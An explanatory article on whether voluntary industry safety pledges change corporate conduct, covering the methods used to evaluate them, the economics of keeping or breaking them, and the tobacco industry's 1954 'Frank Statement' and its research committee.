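# Industry safety pledges and self-regulation codes as predictors of corporate conduct

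## What is an industry safety pledge, and how can its effect be tested?

An industry safety pledge is a public promise about safety that the law does not require a company to make. Companies in hazardous industries have made many of them, usually after a disaster or a scare. American cigarette makers made one in 1954, after research linked smoking to lung cancer. Nuclear operators made theirs after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and chemical manufacturers after the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made pledges too.

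Regulators, investors and people who live near a plant have reason to ask how well a safety pledge predicts a company's conduct. Much of the research uses pollution data, which governments require many companies to report every year. Major accidents are so rare that a plant with none in a decade may just have been lucky.

Pledges take five main forms, which differ in who writes the promise and who checks it:

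- A single company can make a promise of its own. McDonald's replacement of its Styrofoam "clamshell" boxes with paper packaging is the example in Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*.
- Several companies or associations can issue a joint public statement. In 1995 a group of German industry associations declared that they would cut fuel consumption by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005.
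- A trade association can write a code, meaning a set of practices that its members agree to follow. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care, begun in 1989, is the best known.
- An industry can set up and fund a self-regulatory body to make rules for its members and check them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends inspectors to American nuclear plants.
- Outsiders can certify companies against a standard. The Forest Stewardship Council, which environmental groups sponsored, does this for forests.

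A single company's promise seems the weakest of these. Potoski and Prakash (2013) point out in *Green Clubs* that outsiders often cannot observe whether the company is keeping its word, and that the company can change its own policy more easily than rules it shares with others. Shared rules still need enforcement, and Potoski and Prakash list three ways to provide it: outside audits, disclosure of results, and sanctions, meaning any loss that a signatory (a company that has made the pledge or joined the code) suffers for breaking it.

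Governments also run voluntary programmes, in which a public agency writes the terms and invites companies to join. In *Motivating Without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash (2016) distinguish these programmes from promises that industry writes for itself. Both present the same measurement problem, however, and some of the most instructive research is on the government programmes.

### Two meanings of "predictor"

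A pledge can predict conduct in two ways. Companies that are already careful may be more likely to sign, and researchers call the resulting difference between signatories and other companies a selection effect. Or signing may change a company's conduct, because the company now has a reputation to lose or an auditor to satisfy. An insurer setting premiums can use the pledge in either case. A government deciding whether to accept a pledge in place of a law needs signing to change conduct, because under pure selection, companies behave as they would have without the pledge.

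Political scientists have debated the same question about treaties: whether signing changes a state's conduct, or whether the conditions that led it to sign do. In 2000 Beth Simmons studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, whose signatories give up restrictions on their current accounts (broadly, payments for trade and services). She estimated that signing made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen*, tried to account for the conditions that led states to sign and estimated 13 points. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that most of the drop came from other changes von Stein had made to the statistical model, and that their own comparison of similar states gave a figure close to the original.

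Governments that expect to break a treaty mostly don't sign it, and those that do sign try harder to comply when tempted to break it than they otherwise would. An industry pledge can likewise both filter out companies that expect to break it and change the behavior of those that sign.

Companies with worse records can be more likely to join a voluntary programme. Coglianese and Nash report that firms that join tend to be larger than other firms and to release more toxic material. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, found that dirtier firms tended to join Responsible Care. This is adverse selection, in which a lax programme attracts the worst performers because they gain most from its good name. Membership of such a programme predicts worse conduct. When nearly every company signs a pledge, an outsider learns almost nothing from any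 one signature. For example, Jones (2026), in *Emission Impossible*, found that 84% of S&P 500 companies had disclosed climate targets in 2025.

### Three tests

People who say a pledge worked may mean that the company met its terms, that the company's conduct improved, or that its conduct improved more than it would have without the pledge. Only the third shows that the pledge had an effect, and it is by far the hardest to establish because nobody can observe how the company would have behaved if it had not signed.

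An industry can keep its pledge and improve its conduct without the pledge having caused the improvement. German industry had met most of the commitments in its 1995 declaration by 2000, five years ahead of schedule. Only the cement industry had records long enough for a comparison with the past, and Resources reports that its fuel efficiency improved at about the same yearly rate under the declaration as over the previous two decades, so the declaration probably had little to do with the improvement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that much of the high compliance with treaties likewise occurs because states write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

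A pledge can improve a company's conduct even if the company breaks it. A company that promises to halve its accidents but cuts them by only 30% has broken its pledge, yet it may have cut them far more than it would have without the pledge. Simply counting kept and broken pledges therefore favours companies that promised very little.

A true claim can mislead. Suppose the companies that signed a pledge emitted 100 units of a pollutant in the year before it and 70 units five years later, while the companies that did not sign went from 60 units to 36.

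| | Before | After | Cut in units | Cut in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Non-signatories | 60 | 36 | 24 | 40% |

The signatories can truthfully announce that they cut emissions by 30%, from 100 units to 70, but non-signatories cut theirs by 40%. At that rate the signatories would have ended at 60 units, so by this comparison they emitted 10 units more than would be expected without the pledge.

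In units, however, the signatories cut more. If they would have cut 24 units without the pledge, as the non-signatories did, they would have ended at 76, and the pledge reduced their emissions by a further 6. The same four numbers support both conclusions, and choosing between them requires knowing something about why the non-signatories' emissions fell. Cleaner fuel or a better filter removes a share of whatever a plant emits, so percentages are the natural measure for groups of different sizes. Units would be the better measure if each group had closed one old plant of the same size.

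From 1994, the US Department of Energy ran a voluntary registry where companies could report cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. In *Strategic environmental disclosure*, Kim and Lyon (2011) compared electric utilities' reports with their actual emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, and the emissions of utilities outside the registry fell. About 60% of participants had rising emissions, according to *Power companies turn on the greenwash*, a University of Michigan press release on an earlier version of the work. This does not show that joining the registry made utilities pollute more. Kim and Lyon found no significant effect of participation on changes in carbon intensity.

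### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The most direct method is to compare companies that signed with similar companies that did not. Researchers often do this by matching, which means pairing each signatory with a non-signatory of similar size, product and past record. One of the case studies in Resources made this kind of comparison for Climate Wise, a US government programme for cutting industrial greenhouse gases. The study found little or no effect on fuel use and a slight rise in electricity use, but no detectable difference after two years.

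However, researchers can match companies only on recorded characteristics. Coglianese and Nash describe a study of Performance Track, another US government programme, which publicly recognised facilities that went beyond their legal duties. The study found that members stood out for their managers' support for joining and for how closely the organisation tied its identity to environmental excellence, neither of which pollution registers record.

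A before-and-after comparison of two groups, which economists call difference-in-differences, addresses part of this problem. The researcher measures the change in each group over the same years and subtracts the non-signatories' change from the signatories'. In the invented example, the signatories' cut was 10 percentage points smaller. Any lasting difference between the groups, such as more cautious managers, cancels out if it affects emissions equally before and after the pledge. So does a recession that affects both groups equally. The method assumes that, without the pledge, emissions in both groups would have followed the same trend.

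That assumption matters a great deal for 33/50, a programme that the US Environmental Protection Agency launched in the early 1990s. It asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, counting from 1988, a baseline some years older than the programme itself. Coglianese and Nash set out how far the evaluations diverged:

- Khanna and Damon credited the programme with a cut of about 28% in its first three years.
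- Vidovic and Khanna found that firms had made most of the reductions before the programme started, which suggests that they joined to collect credit for work already done.
- Gamper-Rabindran left out two ozone-depleting chemicals that companies had to phase out under an international treaty, and the benefit in the chemical industry disappeared.

Early improvement can reflect more than selection. Simmons and Hopkins argue that a government may begin complying with a treaty before signing it, to make sure that it can, and that a fair estimate of the treaty's effect should include this preparation. This argument seems harder to make for cuts that companies made before anyone had offered them a programme to join.

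The third method uses an instrumental variable, which is something that pushes some companies to sign but affects their conduct in no other way. A lottery would be ideal. Suppose an association can visit only half the companies in its industry and chooses them at random. Of the companies it visits, 50% sign, compared with 10% of the rest, and emissions in the visited half fall by 2 percentage points more. Because the choice was random, the two halves should have been alike at the start. If the visits affected emissions only by persuading companies to sign, the 2-point difference must come from the extra 40% that signed because of a visit, and the effect on those companies is 2 ÷ 0.4, or 5 percentage points.

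Companies do not sign pledges at random, so researchers look for accidents of history or geography that affected which companies signed, much as a lottery would. Critics look for other ways those accidents could have affected conduct. For example, strong environmental groups in a state could sway a company's decision to join, but firms in states with such groups also made larger cuts in the 33/50 chemicals, and Coglianese and Nash suggest that the threat of regulation may have been greater there. That threat could influence a company's conduct whether or not it had signed. Simmons and Hopkins raised the same objection to von Stein's model, saying she gave no theoretical reason why her variables should affect payment restrictions only through the decision to sign.

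### Vague promises and unreliable records

These methods cannot test a promise with no content. To check whether a company has kept its promise, an outsider needs a stated action or quantity, a date, a starting point and some indication of which sites are covered. Nash found in *Industry Codes of Practice* that American trade association codes set no performance standards, except that some required members to obey the law. Responsible Care asked companies to reduce the risks of distributing chemicals by measures "appropriate to the risk level", but left each company to judge what was appropriate, so it is hard to imagine evidence that would prove a breach. The chemical distributors' code, by contrast, told members to stop doing business with customers whose practices were inconsistent with it, and an auditor with a customer list could investigate whether they had.

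Researchers can still study what companies did after making a vague pledge by choosing a measure such as toxic releases, but the companies can then reply that they had promised something else. Nash acknowledges that Responsible Care covered more than releases, including work with local communities.

Third-party audits, done by someone outside the company and its association, are of limited help if they check only paperwork. The distributors' association required its members to undergo on-site audits by an outside firm. Those audits could confirm that a distributor had a written procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals from trucks, but only a separate, optional inspection covered how its workers actually unloaded them.

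The result of a test can also depend on who keeps the record. Companies in the Department of Energy's registry could report on the whole firm or on single projects, use a historical baseline or a hypothetical one, and count either total emissions or emissions intensity. *Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (Kim and Lyon, 2014) compares the cuts that 54 participating utilities reported for 1995 to 2003 with emissions calculated mainly from fuel records, which a company officer must certify to the federal energy regulator. Many utilities had overstated their cuts, and many others had understated them. Growing companies, which had more dealings with regulators ahead of them, tended to overstate. Companies in deregulated markets tended to understate, which the paper attributes to shareholders' dislike of costly green spending.

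Companies that stop reporting on their pledges also distort the record. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that fell due in 2020. Of these, 633 met their target, 88 missed it, and 320 had stopped mentioning it. The success rate is 88% among companies that disclosed an outcome, but 61% among all the companies. The lower figure probably understates success, since some of the silent companies had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. Among the silent companies whose emissions data allowed a check, 63% would have missed the original target.

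Companies that admit missing a target may fare worse than those that don't. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that had missed their targets, and only 26 of the reports acknowledged it. The press covered three of the failures, all at companies that had admitted them, so a list of broken pledges compiled from news stories would have left out every company that hadn't. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) avoided relying on voluntary disclosure by evaluating the 33/50 program with the Toxics Release Inventory, a register of emissions that plants must report to under American law.

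## Why do companies make safety pledges, and when does it pay to keep them?

Keeping a safety pledge costs money that competitors without a pledge don't have to spend, so a company that signs one usually expects something in return. Some benefits come as soon as it signs, and others only if it does what it promised. The company's motive for signing is therefore a clue to how it will behave afterwards.

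### What companies gain by pledging

After a disaster, companies often want to repair a reputation that the whole industry shares. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) collects evidence that one company's error costs its competitors money. When one drug company recalled a product, a portfolio of shares in 50 rivals fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, an executive at Amoco, another oil company, complained that people had painted his firm "with the same brush". Barnett and King's own study of chemical accidents found that such spillovers grew after a major crisis.

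Companies in an industry share a reputation when outsiders struggle to tell the careful ones from the careless ones. Scholars call this a reputation commons, by analogy with a common pasture that any one herder can overgraze. It gives careful companies a reason to pledge as a group rather than each publish detailed data about itself. Lenox points out that if one company published such data, outsiders would have no comparable data from its competitors, and activists might target the company because they could now scrutinise it.

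A pledge can also limit liability. If an injured party sues, a company that followed its industry's standard practices can cite this as evidence of due diligence. Lenox notes that this can help even a company whose environmental record is worse than average, because following the practices suggests that it was not wilfully negligent.

Winning customers seems to be a weaker motive, at least among shoppers. Potoski and Prakash cite research in which women were more likely to buy clothes if they learned that the maker belonged to a programme to reduce water pollution. The information made no difference to men or to shoppers at outlet stores. Business customers can be more demanding. American carmakers, for example, require their main suppliers to adopt ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Staff matter too, since protests and bad publicity make it harder to hire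 and keep good employees.

The economist Thomas Lyon (2003), writing in the magazine *Regulation*, concludes that companies go beyond the law mainly to influence regulation. He doubts that savings from cleaner production explain much, though companies sometimes cite them. He describes a project in which an environmental group helped Dow Chemical cut toxic emissions at a Michigan plant by 37% and save $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other firms to try something similar, and none accepted.

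Companies can earn gentler treatment under existing rules by making a pledge. The US Environmental Protection Agency promised no favours to companies that joined its 33/50 programme, but Innes and Sam (2008) found that inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other firms.

A company can also gain from a pledge by encouraging a law that will hurt its competitors more. DuPont was the world's leading maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. By the 1970s its patents had expired and profit margins were low. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required CFC production to fall by half by 1999. In 1988, after new evidence of damage, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999, and two years later governments tightened the treaty to require a complete phase-out by 2000. DuPont had a substantial lead in substitutes, so it gained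 more than anyone else. Lyon argues that DuPont's action persuaded regulators because it showed that a phase-out was affordable, which lobbying alone might not have done.

A company with DuPont's motive has good reason to keep its pledge, because it has to show that what it promised can be done. But a company that only wants to calm the public after an accident may get most of what it wants by announcing the pledge.

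### Pledging to forestall a law

Most industries that pledge together want to avoid a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, set out the standard model of how this works. It has three stages:

1. Firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily.
2. Citizens observe the cut and decide whether to organise a campaign for a law, which will cost them time and money.
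3. If they campaign, citizens and firms both lobby, and the government sets a compulsory limit. If they don't, the voluntary cut stands.

Firms can work out in advance whether citizens will campaign for a law. Suppose a campaign would cost citizens $4 million and would certainly win a law cutting pollution by 100 tonnes, and each tonne cut is worth $100,000 to them. If firms do nothing, the law is worth $10 million and citizens will campaign. If firms have already cut 60 tonnes, the law would cut only 40 more, worth $4 million, so citizens would gain nothing after paying for the campaign. Firms therefore cut 60 tonnes, citizens don't campaign, and the firms avoid paying to cut the other 40.

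The size of the cut depends on how credible the threat is. If organising a campaign cost $7 million, a cut of 30 tonnes would be enough to prevent it. If it cost more than $10 million, citizens would never campaign and firms would have no reason to cut anything.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on American releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. Firms reduced their releases more in states with higher membership. This fits the model, but a state with many conservationists probably also has more potential boycotters, more lawsuits and more employees who care about pollution, so the test can't easily separate the threat of a law from these other pressures.

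In the example, pre-emption does not harm citizens. A law would give them $10 million of benefit less $4 million of campaign costs, and the voluntary cut gives them the same $6 million without a campaign. Firms are better off, so society gains overall. Maxwell and colleagues derive general conditions for this result, taking into account the costs of influencing policy. Lyon adds that citizens can still use the money they saved to campaign later if the voluntary effort disappoints them. However, the air contains 40 tonnes more pollution than it would have under the law, and the people who breathe it may not be the ones who were spared the cost of campaigning.

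The result also depends on what the government does next. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a regulator who must work to get a law through the legislature. A firm that cuts some pollution early leaves less for a law to achieve, so the regulator puts less effort into passing one and it becomes less likely to pass. The early cut still benefits society if a law is the regulator's only option. But if the regulator can negotiate a voluntary agreement instead, the weaker threat of a law gets the firm easier terms, and society ends up worse off than without the early cut. In a variant where the regulator can influence the law's strictness but not its chance of passing, the early cut doesn't affect welfare.

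Voluntary programmes run by governments can cause harm in a similar way. Lyon argues that an industry will fight a proposed law harder if it expects the government to offer a subsidised voluntary programme should the law fail. In 1993 the Clinton administration gave up its proposed energy tax after fierce opposition, and later that year announced a plan built around subsidies and voluntary programmes, including Climate Wise.

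Pre-emption can also harm the public if people settle for too little. In the model, citizens know exactly what a voluntary cut is worth. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how real voters, activists and officials respond. They asked about support for strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described a voluntary programme and asked again. The programme was either demanding (containers with 70% recycled content) or modest (30%), and either all companies or only half took part.

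Modest programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, and the share of companies taking part mattered more than how much each company did. Malhotra (2019) reports that, in simulations based on these results, the side favouring regulation prevailed in 68% of cases without self-regulation, 16% when every company joined a modest programme, and 4% when every company joined a demanding one. An industry can therefore get most of the political benefit of a demanding pledge from a weak one, as long as every company signs it.

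These were survey responses to descriptions of programmes, so real campaigns may go differently. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) proposed the rival hypothesis that support for a law rises after companies adopt a practice voluntarily. DuPont's effect on the CFC treaty would be an example of this among governments.

The model of Maxwell and colleagues concerns actual cuts in pollution, which citizens can see, whereas a pledge is a promise of future cuts. If the firms in the example promised 60 tonnes and delivered 50, a law would again be worth $5 million to citizens, and campaigning for one would be worth the cost. But citizens would have to notice the shortfall and be as ready to organise as they were when the industry made its promise, and public anger after a disaster tends to fade.

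### Free riding, adverse selection and moral hazard

When a pledge improves a whole industry's reputation, companies can free ride by enjoying the benefit without signing. If every company did this, there would be no pledge. According to Lenox, a company that would suffer badly from regulation or a boycott may sign anyway, because it would rather bear the cost of the programme than see it collapse, even while others contribute nothing. Potoski and Prakash observe that the largest companies often take the lead for this reason.

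An industry has few ways to punish free riders. American antitrust law prohibits companies from jointly boycotting a competitor, and fines imposed by an association may draw antitrust scrutiny. Members can also usually leave the association rather than accept a penalty.

Lax programmes also suffer from adverse selection, meaning that they attract companies with poor records. Protection in court makes this worse because it benefits those companies most. Membership can also create moral hazard, since a company protected from the consequences of carelessness has less reason to be careful. Lenox warns that the legal benefit can make this worse over time, because courts may judge a company against the usual practice of its industry, which declines if every member takes a little less care.

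Researchers can distinguish adverse selection from moral hazard by checking whether companies' records were already worse before they joined or got worse afterwards. Both make members look worse than non-members, so a single comparison of the two groups can't show which one caused the difference.

Potoski and Prakash address free riding by treating a code as a club. Like a golf club's course, a code's brand name can be reserved for members, and one member's use of it doesn't use it up. The main cost of membership is meeting the code's standards, and a company will pay that cost if customers, investors or regulators reward the brand enough.

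It is difficult to decide how strict the code should be. Stricter standards make the brand worth more but attract fewer members, which makes the brand less well known. Some clubs offer several grades, as the American green building scheme LEED does with its silver, gold and platinum ratings.

Outsiders also have to trust that the sponsor won't quietly weaken the standards once the brand is established. A sponsor can make the standards harder to weaken by requiring large majorities for any change. The International Organization for Standardization, which runs ISO 14001, requires approval from two-thirds of the members that helped develop a standard and three-quarters of all voting members. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), Prakash and Potoski report that companies certified under ISO 14001 on average pollute less and comply better with the law, so such clubs can work.

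Pledges made after a disaster fit the club model less well. The industry wants to restore everyone's reputation, so it tries to sign up every company, and some associations make participation a condition of membership. If every company joins, the brand gives none of them an advantage over its competitors.

### When it pays to keep a pledge

Suppose that a company has signed and is deciding whether to do what it promised. Breaking the pledge saves it an amount *G*. Outsiders detect the breach with probability *p*, and if they do, the company loses *L* in fines, lost contracts and damaged reputation. A company that cares only about its average profit will keep the pledge if

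*G* < *p* × *L*

Suppose a company would gain $10 million by breaking a pledge and lose $30 million if caught. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss is $6 million, so the company breaks the pledge. With a 50% chance, the expected loss is $15 million, so it keeps the pledge. The break-even point is a one-in-three chance of detection. Companies have less reason to keep vague pledges, because outsiders can't detect a breach without knowing what counts as one.

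Now suppose the public blames the whole industry, and ten equal firms share the $30 million loss. The firm that breaks the pledge still gains $10 million but bears only $3 million of the loss.

| Who bears the loss | Chance of detection | Expected loss to the firm | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm alone | 20% | $6 million | Breaks |
| The firm alone | 50% | $15 million | Keeps |
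| Ten firms equally | 20% | $0.6 million | Breaks |
| Ten firms equally | 50% | $1.5 million | Breaks |
| Ten firms equally | 100% | $3 million | Breaks |

When firms share the loss, even certain detection is not enough to make it pay for a single firm to keep its pledge. If all ten firms break the pledge at 50% detection, and the losses add up, each gains $10 million and expects to lose $15 million, leaving each $5 million worse off than if all had kept it. But any one firm that went back to keeping its pledge would give up $10 million to save itself $1.5 million.

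A penalty that falls only on the offender can make keeping a pledge worthwhile. At 50% detection, the fine would have to exceed $17 million, on top of the firm's share of the reputational loss. At 20% detection, it would have to exceed $47 million. A firm large enough to bear 70% of the industry's loss would expect to lose $10.5 million at 50% detection, so it would keep its pledge without any fine.

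Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, reach a similar result for food growers who sell under a regional name, such as Washington apples. Shoppers can't trace a bad apple to its grower, so they judge the whole region on its past average. In the long run, each grower stops improving quality at the point where

price gain from a little more reputation = (1 + *rN*/*s*) × cost of a little more quality

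Here *N* is the number of growers, *r* is the rate at which they discount future income, and *s* is the speed at which shoppers learn about quality. If *r* is 5% and *s* is 0.5, a single grower stops improving quality when the price gain falls to 1.1 times the cost. With ten growers, each stops when the gain falls to 2 times the cost, so quality is lower.

Winfree and McCluskey offer three remedies: tracing products to individual growers, enforcing a minimum standard, or having growers threaten to lower their own quality for a while if the region's reputation slips. Only the first two seem usable for safety, since chemical companies could hardly threaten to run their plants carelessly until a competitor reformed.

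Sharing a name can strengthen the incentive to invest. According to *The Economics of Collective Brands*, if a group can observe each member's investment perfectly and expel those that don't invest, the incentive grows with the number of members, because each has a more valuable name to lose. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2016) finds that a shared brand can produce stronger incentives than separate ones even when consumers can't easily tell members apart. One such case is a group that starts with a poor reputation and is mainly concerned with quality control. An industry that has just had a disaster has the poor reputation, but may not be mainly concerned with quality control.

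### Compliance without the calculation

Many sociologists think this kind of calculation leaves out much of why companies behave well. They argue that people in an industry develop shared ideas of proper conduct through professional networks and training, and follow these ideas without weighing the odds of getting caught each time. Potoski and Prakash cite Joseph Rees's study of American nuclear operators as an example of this approach. In *Social License and Environment Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) describe research suggesting that managers read regulations as a guide to their moral and social duties as well as a list of things that could get them fined. Drawing on the pulp and paper industry, they also argue that companies need a "social license", meaning that the public must find their conduct acceptable whether or not it is legal.

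The keep-or-break condition can account for some of this. Suppose managers would pay $5 million to avoid breaking their word. The net gain from breaking the pledge falls from $10 million to $5 million, so a firm that bears the full $30 million loss will keep its pledge even at 20% detection, where its expected loss is $6 million. When ten firms share the loss, however, each firm's expected loss is only $0.6 million, so managers' dislike of breaking the pledge would have to be worth more than $9.4 million, nearly the whole gain. Staff can have a similar effect by threatening to leave, and they can also raise the chance of detection because they see things that auditors don't.

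The stronger sociological claim is that managers with a firm sense of proper conduct don't calculate whether compliance pays. If so, they should carry on much as before when inspections lapse, while managers who do calculate should cut corners. Lenox doubts the claim, arguing that shareholders tend to remove managers who sacrifice profit to principle, though private companies whose owners accept lower returns may be an exception. He also reads the record of American chemical companies in the early 1990s as evidence that peer pressure and shame failed to keep out companies that joined the industry's code to deflect scrutiny.

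Norms may also matter more in some industries than in others. In *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, a study of trucking, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009) list three influences on whether companies comply: the likelihood of punishment, the public's reactions, and managers' own commitment to obeying the law. They conclude that social norms and pressures are not enough to make trucking companies comply.

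Some companies break pledges because they don't know how to keep them. Potoski and Prakash note that small firms often join a programme because a large customer insists on it, and then lack the staff or expertise to meet its terms. Heavier penalties would do little to help these firms comply, because they need training and technical help.

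## What did the tobacco companies promise in 1954, and what did they do?

On 4 January 1954, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in 448 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million people. They promised to pay for research into smoking and health and to cooperate with public health officials. Lawsuits later forced the companies to hand over tens of millions of pages from their files, so outsiders can compare the pledge with what its signatories privately believed, which is rarely possible in other industries.

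### The meeting at the Plaza Hotel

By 1953 several studies had found that lung cancer patients were more likely than other people to have smoked heavily. That year researchers painted tar from cigarette smoke onto the skin of mice, and many of the mice developed cancer. The press covered the experiments widely.

On 14 December the heads of the largest cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, organised the meeting, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, and the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton took part. A document from the firm's files that year described "only one problem", which was how to establish public confidence. Its author wanted to free millions of Americans from the "guilty fear" they would feel whenever they lit a cigarette.

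Fourteen organisations signed the advertisement, as the text in Frontline's *A Frank Statement* shows. Nine were manufacturers, including Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds, Lorillard, and Brown & Williamson. The other five represented tobacco growers and warehouse owners. Liggett & Myers, another large cigarette maker, did not sign.

### What the advertisement promised

Much of the advertisement is an argument against the new research. The signatories wrote that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed about them, and that nobody had proved smoking to be one. They added that they believed their products were "not injurious to health", a claim that outsiders could check only by learning what the companies privately thought. They also made seven promises:

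| Promise | Could an outsider test it? |
|---|---|
| To treat people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration" | Hardly, since outsiders can't see how a company ranks its motives |
| To cooperate closely with those who safeguard public health | Only in flagrant cases, since the companies named no agency and no action |
| To aid research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" | Partly, by looking at which projects received money |
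| To pay for this on top of the research each company already funded | Only with access to the companies' accounts |
| To set up a joint Tobacco Industry Research Committee | Yes |
| To put a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity and national repute" in charge | Partly, since people can check repute more easily than integrity |
| To appoint an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry" | Yes, by finding out who chose and paid them |

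The companies set no budget or end date, named no outside auditor and accepted no penalty for breaking their promises. They also did not promise in the advertisement to publish the research findings or act on them.

Industry representatives made promises elsewhere that were much easier to test than the advertisement's general language about health. George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, said in 1954 that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it had any knowledge that its product was harmful. In 1955 the television journalist Edward R. Murrow asked Clarence Cook Little, the Committee's scientific director, what would happen if research found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes. Little replied that the public would hear of it immediately and that efforts to remove the substance would follow.

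### Who ran the research committee, and what it studied

The signatories set up the Committee immediately. TobaccoTactics reports that Hill & Knowlton ran it for them from an office one floor below its own in the Empire State Building. Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the companies' joint defence in a federal fraud case, puts the Committee's total spending at more than $300 million between 1954 and 1999, or about $7 million a year from the whole industry.

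The companies had promised disinterested scientists, but they chose the members of the scientific advisory board that decided which research grants to approve. Nobody known to believe that cigarettes caused disease sat on the first board. Some members later had a financial interest in the programme too, including Richard Bing and Hans Meier, who received grants in every year they served. In 1977 R. K. Heimann, then president of American Tobacco, one of the original signatories, wrote that making one person both scientific director and "quasi-grantee" was hardly compatible with an objective and independent programme.

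In 1959 Little listed the Committee's research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. He testified in a 1960 lawsuit that the Committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. This was circular, because the companies had founded the Committee to help find out whether it did. Little also refused to pay for animal experiments, saying they were relevant only to animals. The Committee also did not fund epidemiology, the comparison of disease rates among smokers and non-smokers.

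In 1958 the tobacco company Liggett & Myers complained that the projects the board supported had, "almost without exception", no direct relation to smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 Covington & Burling, a law firm that worked for the industry, described most of the research as diffuse and not designed to test the case against cigarettes.

In January 1964 an expert committee appointed by the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The industry renamed its own Committee the Council for Tobacco Research afterwards, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*. The Council's work later broadened to include animal experiments with cigarette smoke. But in a 1989 survey of scientists with Council grants, only one in six said their research had anything to do with understanding the link between smoking and health.

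### The lawyers' special projects

From 1966 to 1990 the Council also administered a smaller set of studies called special projects. In their 2005 defence, the companies acknowledged that they funded these "for litigation and regulatory purposes" and that the advisory board had no say in approving them. The Department of Justice (2003) alleged that lawyers recommended projects for the companies' approval and then administered them. In the fraud judgment, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Gladys Kessler (2006) treated the projects as part of a joint research effort directed by the companies' executives and lawyers.

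The companies argued that special projects could not have compromised the main grant programme because the two had separate budgets. They also asked researchers to write "special project" when acknowledging the money. However, Sheldon Sommers, who served on the advisory board and was the Council's scientific director from 1981 to 1987, reviewed and approved special projects while taking part in the main programme. The label would also have informed only those medical journal readers who knew what it meant.

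Lawyers sometimes advised on ordinary grants too. In 1978 the Council's legal counsel advised against funding a study of how nicotine affects the nervous system. Sommers considered resigning and protested in a letter, suggesting that the organisation rename itself the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". The Council funded the study two months later. The board prevailed on this occasion, and the companies cite the case as proof of its independence, but a lawyer had still advised a supposedly independent research body on what not to study.

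### What the companies knew and what they told the public

In 1953, the year of the Plaza meeting, a Reynolds chemist named Claude Teague surveyed 78 scientific papers. He concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer, and that animal tests, though inconclusive, indicated that tobacco probably contained carcinogens. In 1956 his colleague Alan Rodgman, who had been analysing smoke from Camel cigarettes, wrote that Reynolds needed a way to remove almost all of a group of compounds that included known carcinogens. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist toured laboratories in the United States and Canada and reported that all but one of the people he met believed smoking caused lung cancer.

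The companies did not share these views with smokers. Weissman told tobacco auctioneers in 1957 that there was "not one shred of conclusive evidence" for the link. In 1962 Rodgman wrote that Reynolds had left much of its data on smoke unpublished because the data concerned carcinogenic compounds or patentable material. Companies ordinarily keep patentable work secret, but withholding findings about carcinogens was the opposite of what Little had promised on television. Around 2000, a federal database held more than 63,000 papers on smoking and health. Together, 29 of the industry's leading executives and scientists had written fewer than 100 of them, and few of those dealt with the health effects of active smoking.

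The companies also broke their promise to cooperate with health officials. In a 1972 memo to the president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying and publicity body, Fred Panzer, one of its vice-presidents, wrote that the industry's strategy for nearly twenty years had been "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He judged that this had worked in court and in politics, where the industry wanted to forestall regulation, but was failing to persuade the public. He proposed giving people ready-made alternative explanations for smokers' illnesses, such as the theory that smokers differ from non-smokers in their physical constitution.

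Panzer also listed encouraging "objective scientific research" as part of the strategy, and other insiders described the Council in similar terms. The research director of Philip Morris wrote in 1970 that the industry was interested in evidence it believed refuted the charge that smoking causes disease. Notes from a 1978 meeting of company officials show they valued the Council mainly for public relations. Kessler ruled that the companies had falsely denied, distorted and minimised the health effects of smoking for decades. She found a scheme to defraud consumers in most, but not all, of the areas the government alleged.

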